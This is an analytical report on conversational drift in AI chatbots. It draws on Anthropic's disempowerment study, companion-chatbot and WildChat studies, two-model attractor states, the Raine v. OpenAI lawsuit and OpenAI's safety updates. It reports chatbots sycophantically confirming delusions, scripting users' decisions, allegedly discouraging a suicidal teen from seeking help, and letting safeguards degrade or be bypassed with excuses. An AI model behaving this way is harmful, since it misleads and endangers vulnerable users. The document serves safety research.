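1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. About 7% remained.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales.
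3. The same model wrote a short description of how the user and the chatbot had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of real quotations.

The researchers saw only the totals and the group summaries, which makes mistakes hard to find. Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings on 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but not for rare events. If 1 in 1,300 conversations gets a severe rating and 1 in 2,600 gets one by mistake, about half of the severe ratings are wrong, and a test on 50 conversations would almost never reveal the problem. The first step also misses some cases. In a separate test, it discarded 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated as moderate or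 severe for at least one kind of distortion.

### Three kinds of distortion

The study looks for three ways a chatbot could undermine a person's judgement. Suppose someone asks whether their partner is manipulative. If the chatbot says yes without good grounds, it may distort the person's *beliefs*. If it tells them to put self-protection above communication, it may replace their own *value judgments*. If it writes an angry message that they send unchanged, it may distort their *actions*.

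A transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor uses it well. They called distortion *actualised* only if the conversation showed signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. The table shows the percentage of all conversations in each category.

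| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.048% | 0.53% | None found |
| Actions | 0.017% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Severe potential for each of the three distortions was less common.

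The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with at most 1.9% of all conversations and less than 1% of those about software. The 8% is not a rate of serious harm, because a conversation can be rated moderate when the user hands over a few significant decisions and keeps asking "what should I do", as people often do with a trusted friend.

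Sharma and colleagues argue that the figures in the last column are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but they checked these labels on only a handful of positive examples, so false alarms could also make the figures too high.

### Patterns over 50 to 100 exchanges

Many of the most worrying patterns appeared in very long conversations. In one group of conversations, which typically ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". In another group, which ran for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, users asked for help with romantic messages. The chatbot supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.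 The users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more. Some people who depended heavily on the chatbot consulted it over as many as 300 exchanges, asking even whether to shower or eat first.

Most of the conversations that could distort users' beliefs escalated, with users building on each confirmation to reach more elaborate claims. Those that could distort value judgments or actions mostly stayed at the same level, as users returned with similar questions about new events. A very long and unhealthy conversation therefore doesn't necessarily involve drift, because the chatbot may be behaving the same way at exchange 100 as it did at exchange 5.

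The evidence for escalation is indirect, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged it from the group summaries, not from individual conversations. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs formed 132 groups, so each verdict covered about 55 conversations on average. The researchers also acknowledge that the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. They looked for escalation only in conversations that had already received a bad rating, which leaves out any that began to escalate and then recovered.

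Claude rarely invented false information. Most often, it agreed too readily with something the user already believed. Anthropic concludes that users voluntarily gave up their own judgement, rather than being passively manipulated, and that Claude went along with it. Anthropic also describes a feedback loop, which fits the summaries better because users built partly on Claude's confirmations.

### High ratings and a rise during 2025

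Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than others. The researchers analysed about 564,000 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have taken actions that didn't fit their values. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers counted expressions of regret as one sign of such actions. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because most of them didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise ratings could therefore make this problem worse.

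The researchers tested whether Anthropic's training encouraged replies that undermined the user's judgement. They used a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, to choose among 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that undermined the user's judgement.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Risky topics became more common, but rates also rose within those topics. The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise continued over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

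Another possibility is that better models led to fewer complaints about basic failures, so other conversations made up more of the sample. This effect was probably small. Negative ratings fell from 24.3% to 16.4%, and removing enough complaints to produce that fall would increase the share of other conversations by only about a tenth.

A change in who was using Claude could matter more. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users changed little, and their messages became only 6–10% more complex. Changes across the population were about three times as large, because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. A rising average can therefore give the false impression that individuals are changing. The study measured coarse features, such as which tasks people attempted, so it doesn't show whether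 users' beliefs or attachment to the chatbot were equally stable.

### From a rate to a number of people

A low rate can still affect many people. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a hypothetical figure that Sharma and colleagues also use. If 0.076% of them have severe potential to distort beliefs, that makes 76,000 a day, or about 28 million a year. The number of people affected depends on how often the same person has such a conversation:

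$$\text{people affected} = \frac{N \times r}{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations in a year, $r$ is the rate, and $k$ is the average number of these conversations per affected person. If $k$ is 1, about 28 million people are affected in a year. If $k$ is 100, because a small group returns every few days, the number is about 280,000. Both would be serious, but the first would call for changing how the chatbot treats everyone, while the second could justify looking for a small group of users who need help. The study can't distinguish between them. The calculation also assumes that the rate for Claude in one week of December applies to other chatbots and to the rest of the year.

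Counting conversations also gives a two-line question the same weight as an all-night chat. If conversations with severe potential averaged 100 exchanges and all others averaged five, the severe ones would make up 1 in 1,300 conversations but 1 in 67 exchanges.

### What single-conversation labels miss

A rating for a whole conversation doesn't record the order of events. One user might arrive convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, and the chatbot agrees immediately. Another might mention a strange noise, and the chatbot brings up spying 40 exchanges later. Both conversations could get the same severe rating, although the chatbot drifts only in the second.

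Changes across chats are even harder to detect. The rating scale gives more weight to repeated behaviour, so a single month-long conversation about the same fear may be rated severe. If the user starts a new chat every morning instead, the same month could appear as 30 mild conversations. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which mainly work on individual exchanges and can miss problems that develop over time.

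*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines four weeks of conversations with an AI companion based on GPT-4.1. Over that time, the chatbot probed less into what users told it, but the share of its replies that pushed back on the user, as labelled by a second model, rose from 2.9% to 6.0%. Differences in what users brought up explained almost none of the change. The rise in pushback shows that a chatbot doesn't always become more agreeable over time.

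### Turn-by-turn studies of public chats

Researchers who want to see the order of events can use two large public collections of conversations. The first version of WildChat contains about a million, from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats (*WildChat*, 2024). LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, mainly from a website where people test and compare models.

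*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) measured users' hostility towards chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Demands and attempts to override the model's rules were most common in the first message, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. Insults, threats and swearing instead became more common over time, rising from 0.53% of user messages at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12 in conversations of at least 12 turns. This comparison follows the same conversations throughout, so the rise can't be due to calmer users leaving early.

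The contrast suggests that people who set out to jailbreak a model often try straight away, whereas frustration takes time to develop. However, the measurements are rough because Zeng and colleagues searched for lists of phrases. An LLM judge found that only 30% of the flagged insults and 12% of the flagged swearing were hostile to the chatbot, so more swearing in fiction or roleplay could explain part of the rise.

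They also found hostile messages after 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies, compared with 1.66% of its other replies. Apologies that don't fix the problem could annoy users further, creating a small feedback loop, but users who are already angry also receive more apologies. When the researchers accounted for whether the previous message was hostile, the increase in the odds of hostility after an apology shrank from 56% to 25%. In comparisons between models, however, those that apologised more received less hostility.

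Differences between models are especially hard to interpret in this kind of data. The rate of harassment in the first message, before the model had written anything, varied 36-fold between models, while the rate after a reply varied about sevenfold. Much of the difference therefore came from who used each model and what they wanted from it. A chatbot's logs may contain more drift because it attracts different users.

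Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, avoided this problem by replaying the same WildChat conversations with different models. They wrote rules against pretending to be human, creating false intimacy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules but a later one broke them. Grok 4.7, the best of the 16 models tested, broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of its replies to single opening messages in the main test. All 15 models tested both ways did worse on whole conversations.

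The higher rate of rule-breaking in whole conversations may not be drift, because a model that writes several replies has several chances to break a rule. If a model writes three replies and each has the same independent chance of breaking one, 39% of conversations corresponds to 15% of replies, about half the rate for opening messages. The replies aren't really independent, and the two tests used different messages, so this doesn't show that models improve as they go on, but the result is compatible with no drift. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 5th place on opening messages to 11th on whole conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 6th to 14th, mainly because of flattery and imitation of human speech, so a test that used only opening messages would have made both look better than they are.

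*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) looks at who introduces harmful content in conversations with companion chatbots. The researchers scored every message for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and recorded who first passed a threshold. It was usually the user, and the chatbots' scores then rose along with the users'. This suggests that chatbots often follow the user's lead, but the method can miss a gradual build-up. If a chatbot's scores rose slowly to just below the threshold and the user then crossed it, the user would count as the one who started it.

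Scoring each message separately causes another problem, because the meaning of a reply depends on what came before. A judge that sees only "Trust your instincts" can't tell whether the chatbot is helping someone choose a paint colour or dangerously encouraging someone who believes that their doctor is poisoning them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored each user message and reply as an isolated pair, and acknowledges this limitation. Giving the judge the whole conversation would help, but the scores for different turns would then be based on much of the same text, so a judge could give similar scores even if the chatbot's behaviour had changed.

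Trends can also differ between collections. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' feedback, most of it negative, became more common in later turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M but was spread more evenly in WildChat. Neither collection represents typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat has unusually many expert users and many requests that look automated. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled IP address.

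The biggest limitation of the public collections for studying drift is that their conversations are short. The English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average fewer than two turns, and the ones that Huang, Zhu and colleagues replayed had at most five. The collections can therefore show how behaviour changes early in a chat, but they contain few of the very long conversations that Anthropic found.

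### Later samples from Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of another million Claude conversations. In about 6% of them, people wanted personal guidance, for example on whether to take a job. Willison (2026) quotes the study as finding sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About 0.5% of all the conversations therefore contained sycophantic guidance. The 25% for relationships does not show an increase from the 8% in December, because it covers any sycophantic behaviour, while the December figure covers moderate or severe potential for distortion.

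According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic has run a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Researchers could use the same method to study drift if a model labelled each turn instead of each conversation and the system reported how the labels changed over time.

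## Telling user-directed from model-originated change

Labels for every turn would show when a conversation changed, but not whether the user or the model changed it. This matters because a chatbot that goes wrong only when users push it is fairly safe for most users, while one that drifts by itself can affect anyone. Researchers can try to separate the two causes by checking who introduced a theme, sending the same user messages to a different model, pairing the same model with a neutral user, or letting two models talk without a human.

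### Who raised it first

The easiest test is to read a transcript and record whether the user or the chatbot first brought up a theme, such as a conspiracy or a romance. This establishes the order of events within that conversation. *Illusions of Intimacy* used a version of this test on companion chatbots and found that the user was usually the first to cross the threshold for harmful content.

Who first raised a topic is weak evidence of what caused a change in the model's behaviour. In Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot, the chatbot mentioned love first, but Roose had already asked whether they could be friends. The cause may also be missing from the transcript, for example if it is in a saved memory of an earlier chat.

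The first mention of an idea can also matter much less than what came after it. Allan Brooks was the first to speculate about physics, but ChatGPT took most of the later steps. Marking every point at which the conversation went further than before, and recording who took that step, would be more informative. Coders may find it difficult to agree on what counts as a step, since the people who labelled the chat logs for Moore and colleagues often disagreed even about single messages.

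### Changing one side at a time

The second test keeps the user's messages the same and changes the model, as the *DelusionEval* replays did. Every model answered the same messages, so the large differences in how often they endorsed delusions must come from the models.

The third test keeps the same model but makes the user neutral. If the model still drifts when the user only asks ordinary questions, the user isn't driving the change. Deciding what counts as neutral is hard. Even "Tell me more" is encouragement when it follows a strange claim, and changing the subject gives the model evidence that it is in an ordinary conversation.

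To test where a change came from, the user has to be neutral from the first message. If the user turns neutral halfway through, the test only shows whether the change persists. Roose ran this second kind of test by accident when he asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot soon returned to the theme of love without a request, but the theme was already in its context.

Statistics from unaltered conversations can't replace these tests, because the user and the model were free to influence each other. Examples include the odds that a romantic reply follows a romantic message, and the regression of a model's position on the user's latest message.

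### When user and model combine

The second and third tests are most useful together. Suppose that researchers test two models with two kinds of user, one neutral and one emotionally charged, and count the conversations in which the model misbehaves. The numbers here are invented:

| | Neutral user | Charged user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 15% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% |

The gap between the best and worst cases is 45 percentage points. Changing only the user, from neutral to charged, adds 10 points for model A. Changing only the model, from A to B, adds 5 points with a neutral user. That leaves 30 points, which appear only when model B meets a charged user:

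$$50 - 5 = \underbrace{(15-5)}_{\text{user alone}} + \underbrace{(10-5)}_{\text{model alone}} + \underbrace{30}_{\text{combination}}$$

Model B's developer could blame charged users, who raise its failure rate by 40 points. A user's lawyer could blame model B, because switching the same user from model A to B adds 35 points. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 75 because each includes the same 30 points, which depend on the user and the model together.

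Splitting the shared part equally would give 25 points to the user and 20 to the model, but nothing in the data supports an equal split over any other. The size of the shared part also depends on the scale, since it makes up two thirds of the gap in percentage points but only about a third in log-odds. The table does show the effect of changing only the user or only the model. For example, replacing model B with model A would prevent 35 failures in every 100 charged conversations, whoever is to blame.

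In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, models rarely confirmed delusional content when the user had no delusion, and the best models rarely did so even when the user had one. Almost all of the roughly 50-point gap between the best and worst cases therefore comes from the combination of a delusional user and a weak model. This follows partly from the definition, since a model has little delusional content to confirm when the user expresses none.

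### Two models and no human

The fourth test removes the human, so nobody can ask for the change. It gives the clearest evidence that models can originate drift. Anthropic reported an example in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how it tested the model. When staff let instances of Claude talk to each other, the conversations tended to end in what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from many different starting points.

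Ko and Geiping (2026) summarise the pattern in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In more than 90% of the conversations, the two instances moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a very small vocabulary. Jake Eaton gave an example in *Claude Finds God*, his interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn", followed by a row of spiral emojis.

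One possible explanation is that small biases compound, with each instance replying slightly more warmly than the other did, until the conversation consists of little besides expressions of warmth.

Ko and Geiping examined whether other models have end states of their own. They had two models debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The debaters were either copies of one model or two different models. The researchers converted each response into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the topic wouldn't dominate the comparison.

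In debates between copies of the same model, both copies started in a shared region of the embedding space, then each moved towards a region of its own. The same thing happened when both had the neutral role of "discussant", so the instruction to take sides wasn't the cause. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score, which is less convincing. It takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the score can't be lower than 1. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two sets of endpoints and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their centres, the definition works out to

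$$S_A = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

Two models whose endpoints were scattered over exactly the same region would both score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. A low score doesn't rule out separate regions either, because a neighbour with tightly clustered endpoints lowers the score. The plotted paths and repeated runs are better evidence.

Newer models also reach the spiritual state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) applied a similar method and again found that each model's dialogues ended in a common region, with some overlap between models. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also placed the dialogues on a scale of six phases, ending with spiritual convergence and symbolic compression. Four models reached these last two phases before the halfway point and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude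 Sonnet 4.5 itself.

These four models come from four different developers, so the pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's training. It may not have arisen independently each time, though, because newer models could have learned it from text about the original finding or from other models' transcripts. The judge's scale is also limited because it describes only one path, from initialisation to symbolic compression. A dialogue that settled into a very different end state would look as if it had stopped early.

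Repetition alone can make a model settle into a repeating pattern, even without a conversation. Ko and Geiping describe earlier work in which a model paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing the result until it alternated between two versions.

### Two copies also steer each other

One could reasonably object to calling any of this model-originated, because when two copies talk, each copy's reply is the other's user message. If one thanks the other warmly and gets an even warmer answer, the second copy is following its partner's lead, just as it might follow a user's. In the 2024 experiment with two copies of LLaMA2-chat, each did pick up the other's instructions within eight turns.

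Ko and Geiping show the same influence more directly in debates between different models. They measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint, where it ends up when debating a copy of itself, towards its partner's. A score of 0 means the model stayed at its usual endpoint, and 1 means it reached its partner's. If model A scores 0.1 and model B scores 0.6, A influenced B much more than B influenced A. The influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced other models, which took on traits such as its habit of commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

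The objection is correct that each turn is part of a feedback loop. But when both sides run on the same weights, the loop's direction must come from the model or from the opening text. The opening can matter. Ko and Geiping mention a study of DeepSeek-V3 in which the input conversation predicted which of several end states the model would reach. However, a neutral opening statement seems unlikely to specify a 20-turn path towards one model's particular style.

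The more important question is whether a model that drifts with a copy of itself would also drift with a person. Simple arithmetic shows why it might not. Suppose that each reply from the model is $g_M$ times as intense as the message it answers, and each message from its partner is $g_U$ times as intense as the reply before it. After $n$ rounds, the intensity has changed by a factor of

$$(g_M \, g_U)^n$$

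Let $g_M$ be 1.1. If the model talks to a copy of itself, the intensity grows by 21% per round and reaches about 17 times its starting level after 15 rounds. With a person who only matches the chatbot's tone ($g_U = 1$), it reaches about four times the starting level. With a person who responds a bit more coolly each time ($g_U = 0.8$), it falls to about 15% of the starting level. Intensity in real conversations has a ceiling and doesn't follow the rule this neatly, but the same small bias in the model can still lead to very different results depending on who answers it. People with outside commitments and a sense of embarrassment will usually dampen the loop, but someone who finds the conversation thrilling will not.

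Conversations between copies therefore show a tendency that a model brings to every chat, but not how often that tendency determines what happens. The tendency behind the spiritual end state could also explain some of the metaphysical themes, such as awakening, that chatbots often wrote about in the chat logs from people who were harmed. Users may not have supplied all of those themes. However, GPT-4o wrote most of those logs, and the evidence for the spiritual state comes from other models. Pairing GPT-4o with a partner that gives the same bland acknowledgement every turn would test the idea directly, because the partner wouldn't amplify the themes.

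### Unplanned drift and deliberate escalation

Two chatbots talking to each other can drift into spiritual bliss, which is strange but mostly harmless. But when a model drifts into behaviour that a jailbreak could also produce, it can be hard to tell from the transcript whether the change was an accident or an attack.

The obvious difference is the person's intent. Someone who escalates deliberately has a goal before the first message and tends to keep returning to it, even after a refusal. Someone who drifts finds a goal during the conversation, so they are more likely to wander between topics. Brooks went from pi to physics, cryptography and levitation, which would be a strange order if he had wanted one of those from the start. The order is only a clue, though, because a frightened person can be single-minded and someone with a plan can take detours.

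In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found that in deliberate attacks, how intent was organised across turns mattered more than how long the conversation was. Conversations without a deliberate attack lack that organisation, so each one should be less likely to end in a jailbreak, but there are far more of them.

Deliberate escalation and drift are both hard to spot in single messages. People who escalate deliberately have a reason to make each message look ordinary, while people who drift usually hide nothing, but each message may be only slightly stranger than the last. Over a whole conversation, people who drift often leave more visible signs. For example, Brooks kept asking for reality checks, which someone steering on purpose would have had little reason to do.

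The categories can also overlap in one person. A user might deliberately get past a warning one evening, after months of unplanned drift towards the subject. A lawsuit over a teenager's death depends partly on how such a case is described.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. The two sides dispute who led the conversations, and both accounts remain allegations.

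In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents' lawyers write that Adam started with questions about geometry and chemistry, began to share his feelings in late 2024 and then brought up thoughts of self-harm himself. They allege that ChatGPT increasingly led the conversations from there. According to the complaint, it validated his despair and told him that it had seen sides of him that his brother hadn't. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one. The lawyers also allege that it gave him information that helped him to harm himself, and that it offered to help write a farewell letter, which he hadn't asked for in the exchange they quote.

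Edelson PC also alleges that, by OpenAI's own records, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. But chatbots usually write much more than their users. ChatGPT wrote more than 11 times as many words as Brooks did, and if the word ratio was similar with Adam, it mentioned suicide less often per thousand words than he did. A reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. Establishing who led would require sorting the mentions by their role in the conversation.

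The escalation figures are ambiguous in a similar way. The lawyers allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If both grew about tenfold, the share of such messages stayed roughly the same. That wouldn't make the situation less dangerous, and OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged more than 20 messages a week by the end. But we can't tell from these totals whether the conversations themselves became darker, and the quoted exchanges are better evidence of that.

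In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and argues that Adam's "misuse" of the product caused or contributed to it, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards. It notes that its terms of use forbid bypassing the safeguards and bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also blames other people for failing to respond to signs of his distress. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's argument that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT.

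The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The parents' lawyers agree that Adam raised the subject, and they quote a message in which he said such thoughts began when he was about 11. His parents also accept that ChatGPT gave him hotline numbers and that he got past its warnings. They say he did this easily by giving harmless-sounding reasons that the chatbot accepted. The two sides still dispute how ChatGPT behaved after that, and whether OpenAI should have expected it.

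In terms of the table above, OpenAI argues that the user was a charged one. That can be true without reducing the model's share, because the table's larger failure occurs when a charged user meets a model that handles such users badly. There is some evidence that GPT-4o was such a model. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called it "insufficiently aligned". Edelson PC cites OpenAI's later tests, in which GPT-4o's success rate on requests for self-harm instructions was 100% with single prompts and 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. The single-prompt tests therefore missed failures, but the number of turns may not have caused those failures if the dialogues were also harder in other ways.

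The full transcripts would allow better tests. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted only selected portions of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Researchers with access could record whether Adam or the model took each step and replay his messages with other models, though neither test would show what he would have done without a chatbot.

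The case is now part of a larger proceeding. On January 30, 2026, a judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The following month, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In August, a new judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

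On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. One father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. A court would learn more from whether the son or ChatGPT used the words first, and what the other made of them, than from the total.

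### Should intent matter if the output is the same?

There is a strong case for ignoring the user's intent when measuring how safe a model is. Dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether the user tricked the model into writing them or got them by accident. A developer that dismissed every failure as misuse would also learn nothing from the failures that ordinary users are likely to run into next.

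But the same output can do more or less harm depending on what the user intended. If the output could help someone hurt other people, a user who planned to get it is more worrying than one who didn't. With delusions, the user who didn't plan it is often the greater worry. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into claiming to be conscious, just to see whether it will, knows where the claim came from, while someone who arrived at the same claim over three weeks of sincere conversation may believe it and act on it.

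Intent also affects responsibility, though less simply than the word "misuse" implies. A researcher who defeats a safeguard to test it and a suicidal teenager who makes up an excuse to keep talking have both bypassed it on purpose, but it seems wrong to treat them alike. The safeguard exists for people in the teenager's state, so a developer should expect some of them to try to get past it. How much that counts against OpenAI legally is for the courts to decide, but a safeguard for people in crisis has to be designed to work even when they don't want it to.

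A chatbot can estimate a user's intent from the conversation, though it can't observe it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask some borderline question is at serious risk. If a certain history of earlier messages is 500 times as common among those at risk as among the rest, then about one in three people who ask the question after that history is at risk, and the right reply to them is different.

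The law firm Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-4o were to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they meant, and that it therefore gave Adam the benefit of the doubt with each new message, despite months of evidence in its memory. If that is right, the accumulated context made the chatbot more intimate without making it more careful. GPT-5.2 Instant did better in the study by Nicholls and colleagues. It became more cautious after 50 turns of Lee's increasingly strange claims, and it could do so without working out whether Lee had planned them.

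## Tests of ways to reduce drift

If changing one thing reduces drift, that thing probably contributed to it. The effect of activation capping, for example, is evidence that a model's position on the Assistant Axis affects its replies. The evidence is weaker when several things change at once, as they usually do when a company fixes a product. A remedy can also work for more than one reason, so although reminders slowed drift in the ADHD experiment, that result couldn't show which theory was right.

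### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT at first correctly refers a suicidal user to a hotline, but much later in the same conversation it gives an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

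The weights don't change during a conversation, so the training's influence on the replies must degrade. OpenAI didn't propose a mechanism, and its example fits most of the theories of drift.

The same post describes a failure that doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. In its example, someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive all day and night. OpenAI wrote that the chatbot might miss the danger and subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A model can make that mistake in its first reply, so preventing drift wouldn't help.

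### The October 2025 update

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the results of an October 3 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI estimated that after the update, replies that fell short of its standards were 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common where users showed unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

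Other measurements gave quite different figures. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated graders judged that the August version of GPT-5 followed the standards 27% of the time and the new version 92%, an 89% drop in failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes these graders as language models. Clinicians compared the new version with the older GPT-4o and found only 39% fewer undesired responses.

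In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If both comparisons applied to the same conversations, the October update would have reduced poor responses by at most

$$1 - \frac{1-0.39}{1-0.25} \approx 19\%$$

The automated scores and the clinicians' ratings come from different tests, so this comparison is rough. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, and noisy ratings can make a real improvement look smaller. Still, the gap is large enough that the automated scores shouldn't replace clinical judgement.

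OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from real-world scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable, and reported that the new version's safety held up better as conversations got longer. The chart covers conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions. These results are good evidence that training can reduce drift without shortening the context. They don't show which features of the long conversations caused the failures, because OpenAI changed the model's training without isolating any one feature.

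OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people. These figures include people who may be in distress, whether or not they got a bad reply, and OpenAI warns that detecting such rare cases produces false positives.

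Some of the improvement disappeared in the next model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI's system card reported that the default model's score on the mental health test fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, and its score for emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%.

### Risk that becomes clear over time

A question about when a colleague leaves work is ordinary unless the user has spent the past hour writing about revenge on that colleague. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training ChatGPT to detect when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request.

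Warning signs are sometimes in a different chat, so OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are not a general memory.

A summary preserves evidence about the user but leaves out most of what the chatbot wrote, which could be an advantage. In the replays of Lee's conversation, the same history made some models more careful and drew others further into the delusion. A summary might make a model more careful without giving it hundreds of its own replies to be consistent with.

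In tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate chats, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

The gains across chats are unsurprising. A model that can't see an earlier chat can respond safely to an innocent-looking request only by being suspicious of everyone, so giving it the missing information should help. The gains within a single chat are better evidence about drift, because the relevant messages were probably already in the context, so the older model's problem was how it used them.

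### Hard tests and ordinary use

A 50% improvement can't be converted into a failure rate. If $b$ is the share of safe responses before the update and $a$ is the share after it, then

$$a = 1.5\,b \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \le \tfrac{2}{3}$$

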